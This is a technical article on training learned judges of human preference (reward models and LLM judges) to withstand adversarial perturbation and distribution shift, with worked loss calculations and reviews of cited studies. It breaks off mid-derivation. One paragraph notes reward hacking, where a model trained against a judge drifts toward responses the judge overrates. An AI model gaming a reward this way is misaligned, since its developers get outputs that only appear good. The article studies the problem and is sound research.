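# Adversarial perturbation training for models of human preference and judgment

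## Learned judges and the human ratings they imitate

A learned judge is a model trained to predict how people would rate an item, or which of two items they would prefer. The items may be chatbot answers, translations or images. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, but a judge trained on tens of thousands of them can score any number of new outputs. Developers use these scores to compare systems and as the reward for training language models.

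A learned judge is useful only while its predictions match what people would say, and its accuracy falls when the raters, or the things they rate, differ from those in the training data. One proposed remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer looks for the small change to the training data that most worsens the judge's predictions and trains the judge to predict well despite it. A number called the radius limits the size of the change. Whether this can help depends on how the judge learns from ratings and on how those ratings can be misleading.

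Learned judges come in three kinds. A reward model gives each response a single score. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters, to output one number for a prompt and a response. A language-model judge writes its verdict as text. The judges trained in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) read a question and two answers and return the letter of the better answer. Learned quality metrics are usually smaller networks built for one medium. LPIPS, a measure of image similarity, returns a distance between two images. Its developers fitted it to people's choices about which of two distorted patches looked more like an original.

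### From pairwise choices to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one. To turn picks into scores, the developer needs an assumption about how scores produce picks. The usual one comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the chosen and rejected responses. The model then gives the probability of the choice as

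$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10 and 9 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over the $N$ comparisons:

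$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

If the reward model gives one response a lead of 2 and the rater picked that response, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If the rater picked the other response, it adds 2.13. This larger penalty for confident mistakes limits the lead when several people compare the same pair and disagree. If four out of five prefer the first response, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the lead is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, where the formula predicts 80%. But if only one person rated the pair, the loss on it keeps falling as the lead of the chosen response grows, so training on that pair pushes the model towards certainty even though people are split four to one.

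### From tokens to a rating distribution

A language-model judge reaches its prediction by another route. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the instructions ask for a rating from 1 to 5. At the position where the rating belongs, one can read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and divide each by their sum, so that they add up to one:

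$$q_k = \frac{P(\text{token } k \mid \text{instructions, item})}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\text{token } j \mid \text{instructions, item})}.$$

The result is a predicted distribution over ratings, but most users keep only the most likely token. If a judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.15, the most likely token is 4, but the mean is 3.1 because it includes the 0.30 probability of a 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean beat the most likely token in every setting they tried, whether the judge rated single items, pairs or lists. They also found that asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict can collapse the spread of the distribution, which often reduces accuracy.

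The 30% probability on a rating of 1 may reflect the model's uncertainty about an item that everyone would rate the same, rather than the share of people who would give it a 1. Some developers therefore train the judge directly on the observed shares of ratings, which requires a measure of how much two distributions differ.

The usual measure is KL divergence. For human shares $P$ and predicted shares $Q$ over the possible ratings $k$,

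$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \ln \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

If people split 80/20 on a pair of responses and the judge predicts 95/5, the majority option contributes $0.8 \ln(0.80/0.95) = -0.137$ to the KL divergence and the minority option contributes $0.2 \ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.277$, for a total of 0.140. A perfect prediction would give zero. An accuracy metric still counts the judge as correct on this item, because it picks the option that most people pick.

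KL divergence also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. A judge that predicted 65/35, the same 15-point error in the other direction, would have a divergence of only 0.054, and one that predicted 99/1 would have 0.429. If the judge gives zero probability to a rating that some people do give, the divergence is infinite. The measure is asymmetric, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.094 instead of 0.140.

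When the Bradley-Terry loss uses the share of people who prefer each response instead of a single recorded choice, the average loss on a pair equals the KL divergence from the human split to the predicted one, plus a constant that depends only on how divided people are. In the 80/20 example, the loss is 0.640, of which 0.500 is the constant and 0.140 is the divergence. Training cannot change the constant, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the divergence, provided that the shares in the dataset are correct.

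### Three sources of mismatch

The shares can be wrong because too few people rated each item, because the population of raters has changed, or because the prompts and responses have changed. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

Begin with the number of raters. The human rating distribution is the set of shares one would find by asking everyone in the population of interest. The dataset holds only the empirical rating distribution, the shares among the few people who actually rated the item. If the population splits 80/20 and three people rate the pair, all three will side with the majority 51% of the time, and the dataset will then record a split of 100/0. About 10% of the time most of the three will side with the minority. They can never record 80/20, whatever they choose. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use a simple expression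 for the error. If $h_k$ is the true share of rating $k$ and $m$ people rate the item independently, the expected squared distance between the observed and the true shares is

$$\frac{1 - \sum_k h_k^2}{m}.$$

For the 80/20 item this is $0.32/m$, or 0.107 with three raters and 0.003 with a hundred.

Li and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for missing human raters on three language-inference tasks, in which raters choose, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The tasks come from ChaosNLI, a dataset with many human labels per item. Votes from 32 language models came as close to the human distribution as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels would on the three tasks. The researchers extrapolate that adding more models of the same sort would barely help, with the figures levelling off at 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The models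 share many of their errors, and averaging does not cancel them.

A preference shift occurs when the raters change but the items stay the same. For example, a company might fit a judge to the ratings of crowd workers, 80% of whom prefer the shorter of two answers to a medical question. The judge learns to predict this 80/20 split exactly. The company then decides that practising doctors should set the standard, and only 40% of doctors prefer the shorter answer. The divergence on this item rises from zero to 0.382, although the answers and the judge are the same. Hiring more crowd workers would not reduce it, because their ratings would only give a more precise estimate of crowd workers' preferences.

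The prompts and responses can also change while the standard of judgment stays the same. This happens whenever someone uses an older learned judge to grade a new language model's answers.

### Old judges and new responses

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such a change in the responses. They used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, and had nine open language models attempt the problems 20 times each. The older, mostly smaller models were right in 17% to 26% of their attempts, and the newer ones in 42% to 50%. The researchers then paired correct and incorrect responses from the same model, so that a judge could not identify the correct response by recognising a model's style. They put the older models' pairs in one training set and the newer models' pairs in another, using the same questions for both.

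The judges started from three base models and were trained with supervised fine-tuning (imitating explanations that led to the right verdict), direct preference optimisation (learning to favour those explanations over ones that led to the wrong verdict), or both. A judge scored a point only if it picked the correct response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows results for the combined method on questions not used in training.

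| Base model | Untrained judge, older / newer responses | Judge trained on older responses, older / newer responses | Judge trained on newer responses, newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 / 27.8 | 58.5 / 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 / 29.1 | 56.7 / 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 / 38.0 | 71.4 / 65.2 | 71.1 |

Across all three base models and all three recipes, a judge trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Stale training data doesn't explain the whole drop, because the untrained judges also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The newer models' pairs are apparently harder to grade. The gain from retraining is clearer evidence of the effect of stale data, since it compares two judges on the same newer responses. Training on newer responses helped in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 2.0 points under supervised fine-tuning alone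 and by 4.0 to 7.6 points under the other two recipes. (In the paper's text, the largest gain is Mistral-24B's, but in its table of accuracies, it is Ministral-8B's under the combined recipe.) On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Performance dropped less in the opposite direction. When tested on older responses, judges trained on newer responses scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older ones.

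Giving the old judge some further training on newer responses takes less compute than retraining it from scratch, but it improved accuracy less in Singh and colleagues' tests. Under direct preference optimisation, further training raised accuracy on newer responses by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three base models, while retraining from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. These results contradict their description of further training as nearly closing the gap to full retraining.

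Judges also usually did worse on questions that were not in their training data than on training questions with new responses, by up to 10.2 points. Memorization may explain part of this drop, since a judge trained on a mathematics problem may have learned its answer.

The labels in this study record only whether an answer is correct, not human taste. The standard of judgment therefore stayed the same, and the losses come entirely from changes in the inputs. Huang, Bu and colleagues reported a related pattern in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Fine-tuned judges could surpass GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on test sets that resembled their training data, but they generalised less well.

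### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

The losses can be larger with preference data. Le and colleagues used three datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on the others in the same category without further training. The next table shows how often their Llama-based reward model agreed with the recorded preference after training on the helpfulness datasets' own labels. Guessing would give 50%.

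| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The reward model trained on the matching dataset comes first in every column, by 3.8 to 11.7 points, even though all three datasets are meant to measure helpfulness.

The paper describes these margins as the effect of a preference shift. In the strict sense, that would mean new raters judging the same items, but here the items changed too. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens, against 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and the preferred responses average 389 tokens, against 56. The labelling also differs: Anthropic's raters simply chose between two responses, HelpSteer3 collected graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4.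 Le and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these factors, so the table doesn't show how much of an 11.7-point loss would remain if the same people had rated both sets.

The main experiment also used weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. This setup stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A teacher model with about one billion parameters learned from half of a dataset's labels. It then estimated the probability that one response was preferred over the other for each pair in the other half, and a student model with eight billion parameters learned from those estimates. The researchers ran the experiment with both Llama and Qwen models.

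On the dataset it came from, the student fell an average of 1.0 point short of an equally large model trained on the dataset's own labels. On an unfamiliar dataset, it fell 6.4 points short of a model trained directly on that dataset. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this larger gap, because it uses examples from the same dataset. One Llama student that came from HelpSteer3 agreed with 75.7% of the preferences in that dataset but with only 54.4% of those in Anthropic Helpful, which is not far above guessing.

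Le and colleagues also attribute 5.2 points of the 6.4-point shortfall to the change of dataset, because a model trained on the source dataset's own labels still fell that far short on the unfamiliar one. The teacher's imperfect labels account for only the remaining 1.2 points. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal representations of a response move away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. With HelpSteer3 as the training set and Anthropic Helpful as the test set, ANCHOR raised the Llama student's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% but lowered the Qwen student's from 59.4% to 56.8%. Averaged over all the transfers, it cut the shortfall from 6.4 points to 5.5, and nearly all of the remainder came from the change of dataset.

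## The worst case, the perturbation set and its radius

A developer rarely knows which way a judge's training data is wrong. The ratings may overstate or understate the majority's share, and next year's users may be stricter or more lenient than this year's. With adversarial training, the developer doesn't have to guess the direction, because a search procedure called the adversary looks for the most harmful change within the radius.

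### Training as a min-max problem

Let $z_i$ be a training example, meaning an item together with its ratings, and let $L(\theta; z)$ be the loss of a judge with parameters $\theta$. The perturbation set $\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(z_i)$ contains every changed version of the example that the adversary may use, and the radius $\epsilon$ limits how far these versions can lie from the original. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the $N$ recorded examples. Adversarial training solves

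$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{z' \in \mathcal{E}_\epsilon(z_i)} L(\theta; z').$$

In practice, training alternates between two steps. The adversary holds the parameters fixed and searches for the version of each example with the highest loss. The training algorithm then holds those versions fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. The adjusted judge has different weak points, so the search begins again. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the original example, and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

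The inner maximum seldom has an exact solution when the adversary changes the input to a neural network, so most methods approximate it by projected gradient ascent. (The literature usually says "projected gradient descent", or PGD, even when the search climbs.) The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the example raises the loss fastest. The search takes a step of size $\eta$ in that direction. If the step leaves the perturbation set, the search returns to the nearest point inside it, an operation written $\Pi$:

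$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{E}}\big(z^{(t)} + \eta \, \nabla_z L(\theta; z^{(t)})\big).$$

Suppose an example consists of two numbers and the radius is a Euclidean distance of 0.1. A first step that adds 0.12 to one number and 0.16 to the other covers a distance of 0.2, so the projection halves both changes, to 0.06 and 0.08. The gradient may point in a different direction at this new point, and the next step can then move along the edge of the set to a point with higher loss.

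The search can also stop too early. Li and Qiu (2021) point out in *TAVAT* that the inner problem is not concave. The loss can therefore have several peaks, and the ascent may stop at a low one. The judge is then trained on the worst changes the search found, but worse ones may exist.

### From pixels to word embeddings

The method began with image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a tiny change to an image can make a network misclassify it with confidence because many small changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of size 0.1, positive or negative, and sums the results. If the adversary moves every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically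 moves by about 0.7.

Neural networks are not linear, but they proved close enough to linear for a single step to work. For an image $x$ the step is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x)\big).$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the changed images at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Adversarial training lowered this to 17.9%. Networks trained on random changes of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. In one comparison, adversarial training also lowered the error on unchanged images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

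*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, made the min-max formula central to the subject. Under this formula, anyone who claims robustness must specify the class of attacks that the claim covers. Multi-step projected gradient ascent became a standard way to train against these attacks.

A word cannot be changed by a small amount, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. A perturbed embedding generally matches no actual word, so an attacker could not type it. The paper therefore does not claim to defend against attackers and offers the method only as a regulariser, a way to stop a model from fitting accidents of its training data. On IMDB film reviews, a variant that penalises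 any change the perturbation causes in the model's prediction, and so needs no labels, cut the error from 7.39% to 5.91%. Every adversarial variant did better than every variant with random noise.

### What the adversary may change

The adversary can change three parts of a learned judge's training data, namely the ratings of an item, the make-up of the dataset, and the text or image that people rated. This gives it more options than it has when the data is only an image and a label.

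Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, perturb an item's ratings and leave the item unchanged. The perturbed shares must form a valid distribution within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of the observed ones. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an observed split of 80/20 can become anything from 73/27 to 87/13. These perturbations are meant to account for sampling error. The conference version of the paper, *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), calls the observed shares "merely noisy estimates" of the true ones. The same set could also represent a shift in preferences.

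*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. It argues for perturbing the preferences rather than the prompts and responses, because the developer understands and controls the process that produces the prompts and responses, while people's preferences are noisy in a way that more data is unlikely to fix. This is reasonable for a company's own training pipeline but fits a judge less well. A judge often has to grade responses from models that did not exist when its training data was collected, and Singh and colleagues found that such responses lower its accuracy.

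An adversary that works on the whole dataset has a single budget, $\rho$, instead of one for each item. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q, \hat{P}) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[L(\theta; z)\big],$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the recorded dataset, $Q$ is the changed one and $D$ measures the difference between them. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The adversary may spend the entire budget on a few examples and leave the rest untouched. The researchers have preference shift in mind, since users' preferences differ by region and demographic group and change over time.

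$D$ determines which of these shifts the adversary can imitate. When $D$ is KL divergence, the adversary can only reweight the recorded examples. If 5% of the choices in a dataset came from doctors, it could raise their weight, but if no doctor took part, it could not add a doctor's opinion. When $D$ is Wasserstein distance, the adversary can move examples to places where the dataset has none. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. For examples, someone has to choose a cost function that defines how far apart any two are. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this function may not match what people regard as similar.

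*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) measures shifts in prompts by total variation distance, the fraction of the data that would have to be replaced to turn one dataset into the other. With $\rho = 0.1$, the share of medical prompts could rise from 30% to 40%. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes shifts in the mix of groups, in the prompts, and in the preferences given a prompt, and says no earlier robust version of DPO covers all three under one objective.

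Finally, the adversary can change the text or image, which could represent rewording, image compression or the unfamiliar style of a newer model. This approach assumes that the correct rating stays the same, because nobody asks raters about the changed item. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as a substitute for a human labeller that copies labels from nearby points. Copying the label is usually safe for a blurred digit, but changing one word in an essay can make a true statement false, and raters might then score it differently.

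### Radii in different units

Each method measures its radius in its own units, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 may be a large change in one method and negligible in another.

| What the adversary changes | What the radius measures | Values in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of one item | Euclidean distance between two sets of shares | Chen and colleagues: 0 to 0.25 |
| Weights of examples | KL divergence, set indirectly through a temperature $\tau$ | Xu and colleagues: $\tau$ of 0.005 to 0.1 |
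| Positions of examples | Wasserstein distance, in units of the chosen cost | Xu and colleagues: 0.005 to 0.01 |
| Pixels of an image | Largest change to any one pixel value | Goodfellow and colleagues: 0.007 to 0.25 |
| Word embeddings | Euclidean length of the change to the whole text | Miyato and colleagues: 5.0 |

A radius of 0.25 means different things for ratings and for MNIST. For ratings, it limits the Euclidean distance between the original and changed shares, and the largest possible distance between two sets of shares is about 1.41. For MNIST, it limits the change to each pixel separately, so moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a Euclidean distance of 7. The pixel radius also depends on the scale of the stored values. MNIST values run from 0 to 1 here, and on a scale of 0 to 255 the same radius would be about 64. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues'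 radius of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

The radius of 5.0 for word embeddings is small relative to a typical review. The average IMDB review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers. Miyato and colleagues rescaled these numbers to have a variance of one, since the network could otherwise have made the embeddings so large that the perturbation no longer mattered. The embeddings of a typical review then have a combined norm of about $\sqrt{239 \times 256} \approx 247$, and a change of 5.0 is 2% of that. In a 20-word review it would be 7%. A limit on the whole text also lets the adversary concentrate its change on a few words, which is one reason Li and Qiu set limits for individual tokens as well.

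Unlike a smaller radius, a smaller temperature $\tau$ in Xu and colleagues' KL method makes the adversary stronger. At $\tau = 0.1$, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's receives 2.7 times the weight, and this ratio grows as $\tau$ decreases.

Converting the units would not make the methods equivalent, because the sets differ in shape as well as size. For example, reweighting existing data cannot reproduce a reworded answer. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* states, "The ambiguity set, not only its radius, defines the protected shift." An ambiguity set is a perturbation set for a whole dataset.

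### Attackers and ordinary change

An attacker searches for a judge's weak points, so the worst case is a sensible forecast of what the judge will face. Most distribution shifts, such as replacing crowd workers with doctors as annotators, are not designed to expose the judge's mistakes, so the loss they cause may be far below the maximum.

If the real change lies inside the perturbation set, the judge's loss cannot exceed the true worst-case loss. But lowering that bound can raise the loss under the change that actually happens. Suppose people split 80/20 on a pair of responses, and the adversary can move the majority's share anywhere between 60% and 100%. One judge predicts 80/20 and a more cautious one predicts 65/35. With the loss used for pairwise choices, the worst case for both is a 60/40 split, where the cautious judge does better, at 0.678 against 0.778. If the split instead moves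 to 90/10, the cautious judge does worse, at 0.493 against 0.362. It also does worse if nothing changes, at 0.555 against 0.500. Whether caution was the better choice depends on how likely each of these outcomes was.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model needs to withstand the shifts its users can expect to meet. Even human judgment, he observes, is not robust to every adversary. Somebody could paint a mule to look like a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. Where attacks are the concern, keeping attackers away from the model's inputs may work as well as training.

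Vandenburgh also questions whether changes that are smaller in the data are more likely to occur in the world. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left for a chest X-ray, almost every pixel may differ. A perturbation set defined by pixel distance would exclude this everyday change but include patterns of noise that no X-ray machine produces. Similarly, a polite rewrite of an answer may alter every word without changing any rater's opinion.

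Judges that supply the reward for training a language model are a harder case. Training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge scores highly, including responses that the judge overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. The model's responses drift towards the judge's mistakes much as an attacker's would, even though nobody intends an attack. They can also drift far from the judge's training examples, outside any small radius around them.

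### A radius for human ratings

Ratings are the one case in which the radius has a natural meaning, because we can calculate how far the observed shares will usually fall from the true ones. The expected squared distance, given earlier, is $(1 - \sum_k h_k^2)/m$ for true shares $h_k$ and $m$ independent raters. Its square root is a typical distance in the same units as Chen and colleagues' $\epsilon$. The next table applies this formula to an item on which the population splits 80/20 and compares the results with two preference shifts. All the figures are calculated rather than experimental.

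| Source of the difference | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Sampling error, 1 rater | 0.57 |
| Sampling error, 5 raters | 0.25 |
| Sampling error, 25 raters | 0.11 |
| Population moves from 80/20 to 50/50 | 0.42 |
| Population moves from 80/20 to 40/60 | 0.57 |

With 25 raters, a radius that allows for sampling error covers only about a quarter of the distance to an even split. To protect against a shift that large, a developer would need a radius of 0.42, which would train the judge to discount ratings that are already quite accurate. With one rater, sampling error is typically larger than the shift to an even split. A radius of 0.57 around a single vote for the first response includes every split from 100/0 to 60/40.

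The largest radius Chen and colleagues tried, 0.25, matches the typical error on an 80/20 item with five raters, the number who labelled each item in two of their four datasets. In a third, MT-Bench, some items have only one human label, and with one label the typical error on an 80/20 item is more than twice that radius.

Even with five raters, 0.25 is a typical error, not an upper bound. Five raters can produce only splits such as 100/0, 80/20 and 60/40. If the true split is 80/20, the observed shares are at least 0.28 away from it unless exactly four raters side with the majority, which happens 41% of the time. A radius of 0.25 would therefore miss the true split more than half the time, while a radius of 0.29 would include it 94% of the time.

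The right radius also differs between items. With five raters, the typical error is 0.14 for an item that splits 95/5 and 0.32 for one that splits 50/50, so a single radius is too large for clear cases and too small for contested ones. Putting the observed shares into the formula in place of the unknown true ones gives each item its own radius, but that radius is zero whenever all the raters agree, even if there was only one rater.

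Sampling errors and preference shifts also differ in how they correlate across items, which no distance for a single item can capture. Sampling errors on different items are independent, so they largely cancel across thousands of similar items, and a judge that does not memorise individual ratings can learn the true average from noisy data. A preference shift does not cancel if it pushes ratings the same way on every item, as when a new group of raters consistently prefers longer answers.

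## Training a judge on perturbed human ratings

A judge trained on five ratings per item can learn the tendencies of those particular raters. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues train a language-model judge on the worst-case ratings for each item within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of the observed ones. They released the method as a preprint in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year.

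The conference abstract lists the same components as the preprint (KL divergence, cross-entropy and adversarial training) but gives a different reason for the adversary. Chen and colleagues say there that it stops the judge from overfitting to an imperfect estimate of what people think, whereas the preprint's abstract says it makes the judge robust to perturbed distributions. They also claim "competitive" accuracy in the conference abstract, whereas the preprint claimed improved accuracy. The formulas and settings below come from the preprint.

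### A loss with two targets

The judges are the open language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues prompt each judge to give a label without reasons, so the label comes first in its output. They compute the prediction $q$ from the probabilities of the label tokens, after merging synonyms, and compare it with the empirical rating distribution $p$.

They use only the five most likely tokens, because OpenAI's interface returns only five and they wanted to treat all models alike. They consider the remaining tokens negligible, since their probabilities are often below one in a million. Ignoring them is reasonable for measuring accuracy but less so for KL divergence. If one rater in five chose a label and the judge gives it a probability of one in a million, that label alone adds 2.4 to the divergence.

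The loss on one item combines the whole distribution with the majority label $r$:

$$L = \alpha \, D(p \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\ln q_r).$$

The second term is the cross-entropy on the majority label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Chen and colleagues compare this to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from both a larger model's probabilities and the correct answers. They say that a little cross-entropy stabilises training.

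It also changes the judge's best prediction. The loss is lowest when $q$ equals $\alpha p$ plus an extra $1-\alpha$ on the majority label. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value used in the robustness tests, the best prediction for an item that splits 80/20 is 84/16. So even without an adversary, the loss favors predictions somewhat more certain than the raters were.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) tested training on the full shares without an adversary. They trained a small classifier on fixed text or image representations, using either the shares or the majority label as the target. Compared with training on the majority label, training on the shares lowered the KL divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on a set of politeness ratings and 32% on a set of ambiguous photographs. (The abstract gives 32% as the average, but the figures in the results table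 average 20%.) Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and barely changed on the other two.

When annotators legitimately disagree, they argue, the observed distribution is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it." This is mostly compatible with the work of Chen and colleagues, whose adversary makes sense only if the observed shares are noisy. A split among raters can reflect a real split in the population, and five raters can still measure that split badly. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, so its shares are fairly precise. The politeness dataset averages 6.7 labels per item, so its shares are a poor measurement, even though they are the best available target.

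### Five steps uphill

With the adversary added, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{p' \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[ \alpha \, D(p' \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\ln q_r) \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ contains every valid distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of $p$. The majority label stays fixed, so the adversary can only raise the KL term.

The search uses projected gradient ascent, starting at $p' = p$. Each step computes the derivative of the divergence with respect to each share, $\ln(p'_k/q_k) + 1$, and adds 0.05 times that derivative to the share. A convex-optimisation solver then finds the nearest point in $\mathcal{E}$. After five steps, the judge trains on $p'$ for that item, and the search starts again at the next training iteration.

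Suppose the raters split 80/20 and the judge predicts 70/30. (Neither this example nor the derivations that follow it are from the paper.) The derivatives are 1.134 for the first label and 0.595 for the second. The step takes the shares to 0.857 and 0.230, which sum to 1.086. The projection subtracts half of the excess over 1 from each, leaving 0.813 and 0.187. The next four steps work the same way but get longer, because the gap between target and prediction keeps growing.

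| Steps taken | Target | Distance from observed shares | KL divergence from target to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 / 20.0 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 81.3 / 18.7 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 82.9 / 17.1 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 84.7 / 15.3 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 86.9 / 13.1 | 0.098 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 89.5 / 10.5 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

The table assumes that the radius never limits the search. A radius of 0.05 would stop the search at 83.5/16.5, and a radius of 0.10 at 87.1/12.9. The other three non-zero radii that Chen and colleagues tried, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, all give the same target of 89.5/10.5, because five steps cover a distance of only 0.135. The worst distribution within a radius of 0.25 is 97.7/2.3, with a divergence of 0.266, so the search finds less than half of the maximum loss in the formula.

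The search goes further when the judge's prediction is further off. If the judge predicted 99/1 for the same item, the search would move in the opposite direction and reach the edge of the 0.25 set on its third step, at 62.3/37.7. Such overconfident predictions are common in language models not trained on rating distributions, so the radius probably matters most early in training.

### Where the printed search leaves the judge

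When the judge trains on the new target, the strength of the correction depends on the gap between the target and the judge's prediction. (This gap is the derivative of the KL term with respect to the judge's log-odds, $\ln \frac{q}{1-q}$.) In the example, the judge predicts 70% for the first label. The gap is 10 points to the observed 80% and 19.5 points to the adversary's 89.5%, so the adversary roughly doubles the correction without changing its direction.

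Suppose the judge predicts exactly 80/20. Every ratio $p'_k/q_k$ equals one, so both derivatives equal one. The step then raises both shares equally, and the projection undoes it, leaving the target unchanged. If the judge's prediction drifts slightly to either side of 80%, the target moves to the other side, so training pushes the judge back towards the observed shares harder than ordinary training would.

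For a single item with two labels, the KL term has the same stationary point with or without the printed search. The search only amplifies errors around that point. Near an exact fit, five steps multiply a small error by about 1.6 on a 60/40 item, 2.1 on an 80/20 item and 8 on a 95/5 item. This makes the judge fit the label shares more closely, which is an odd way to protect it from noise in those shares.

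The adversarial search counteracts the pull of the cross-entropy term. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and no adversary, the best prediction for the 80/20 item was 84/16. With the five-step search, the two pulls balance at about 82/18. At that point the search moves the target by only 0.033, which is within every non-zero radius in the paper, so the choice among them doesn't affect the result.

A real judge has to fit thousands of items with one set of parameters, so it cannot fit each one separately. For such a judge, the amplification works more like reweighting the dataset, with more weight on items the judge gets badly wrong and on items with lopsided ratings. That might well be useful, but Chen and colleagues describe a different benefit, that the judge aligns with every plausible distribution in the set.

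### The exact worst case with two labels

With two labels, one can solve the printed objective exactly and see what a perfect search would ask for. Write $p$, $p'$ and $q$ for the observed, perturbed and predicted shares of the first label. Any increase in one share is a decrease in the other, so a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon$ allows $p'$ to move by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{2}$. The adversary can therefore choose any value in the interval $[a,b]$, where

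$$a = \max\!\big(0,\; p - \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sqrt 2}\big), \qquad b = \min\!\big(1,\; p + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sqrt 2}\big).$$

The divergence is

$$D(p' \,\|\, q) = -H(p') - p' \ln q - (1-p')\ln(1-q),$$

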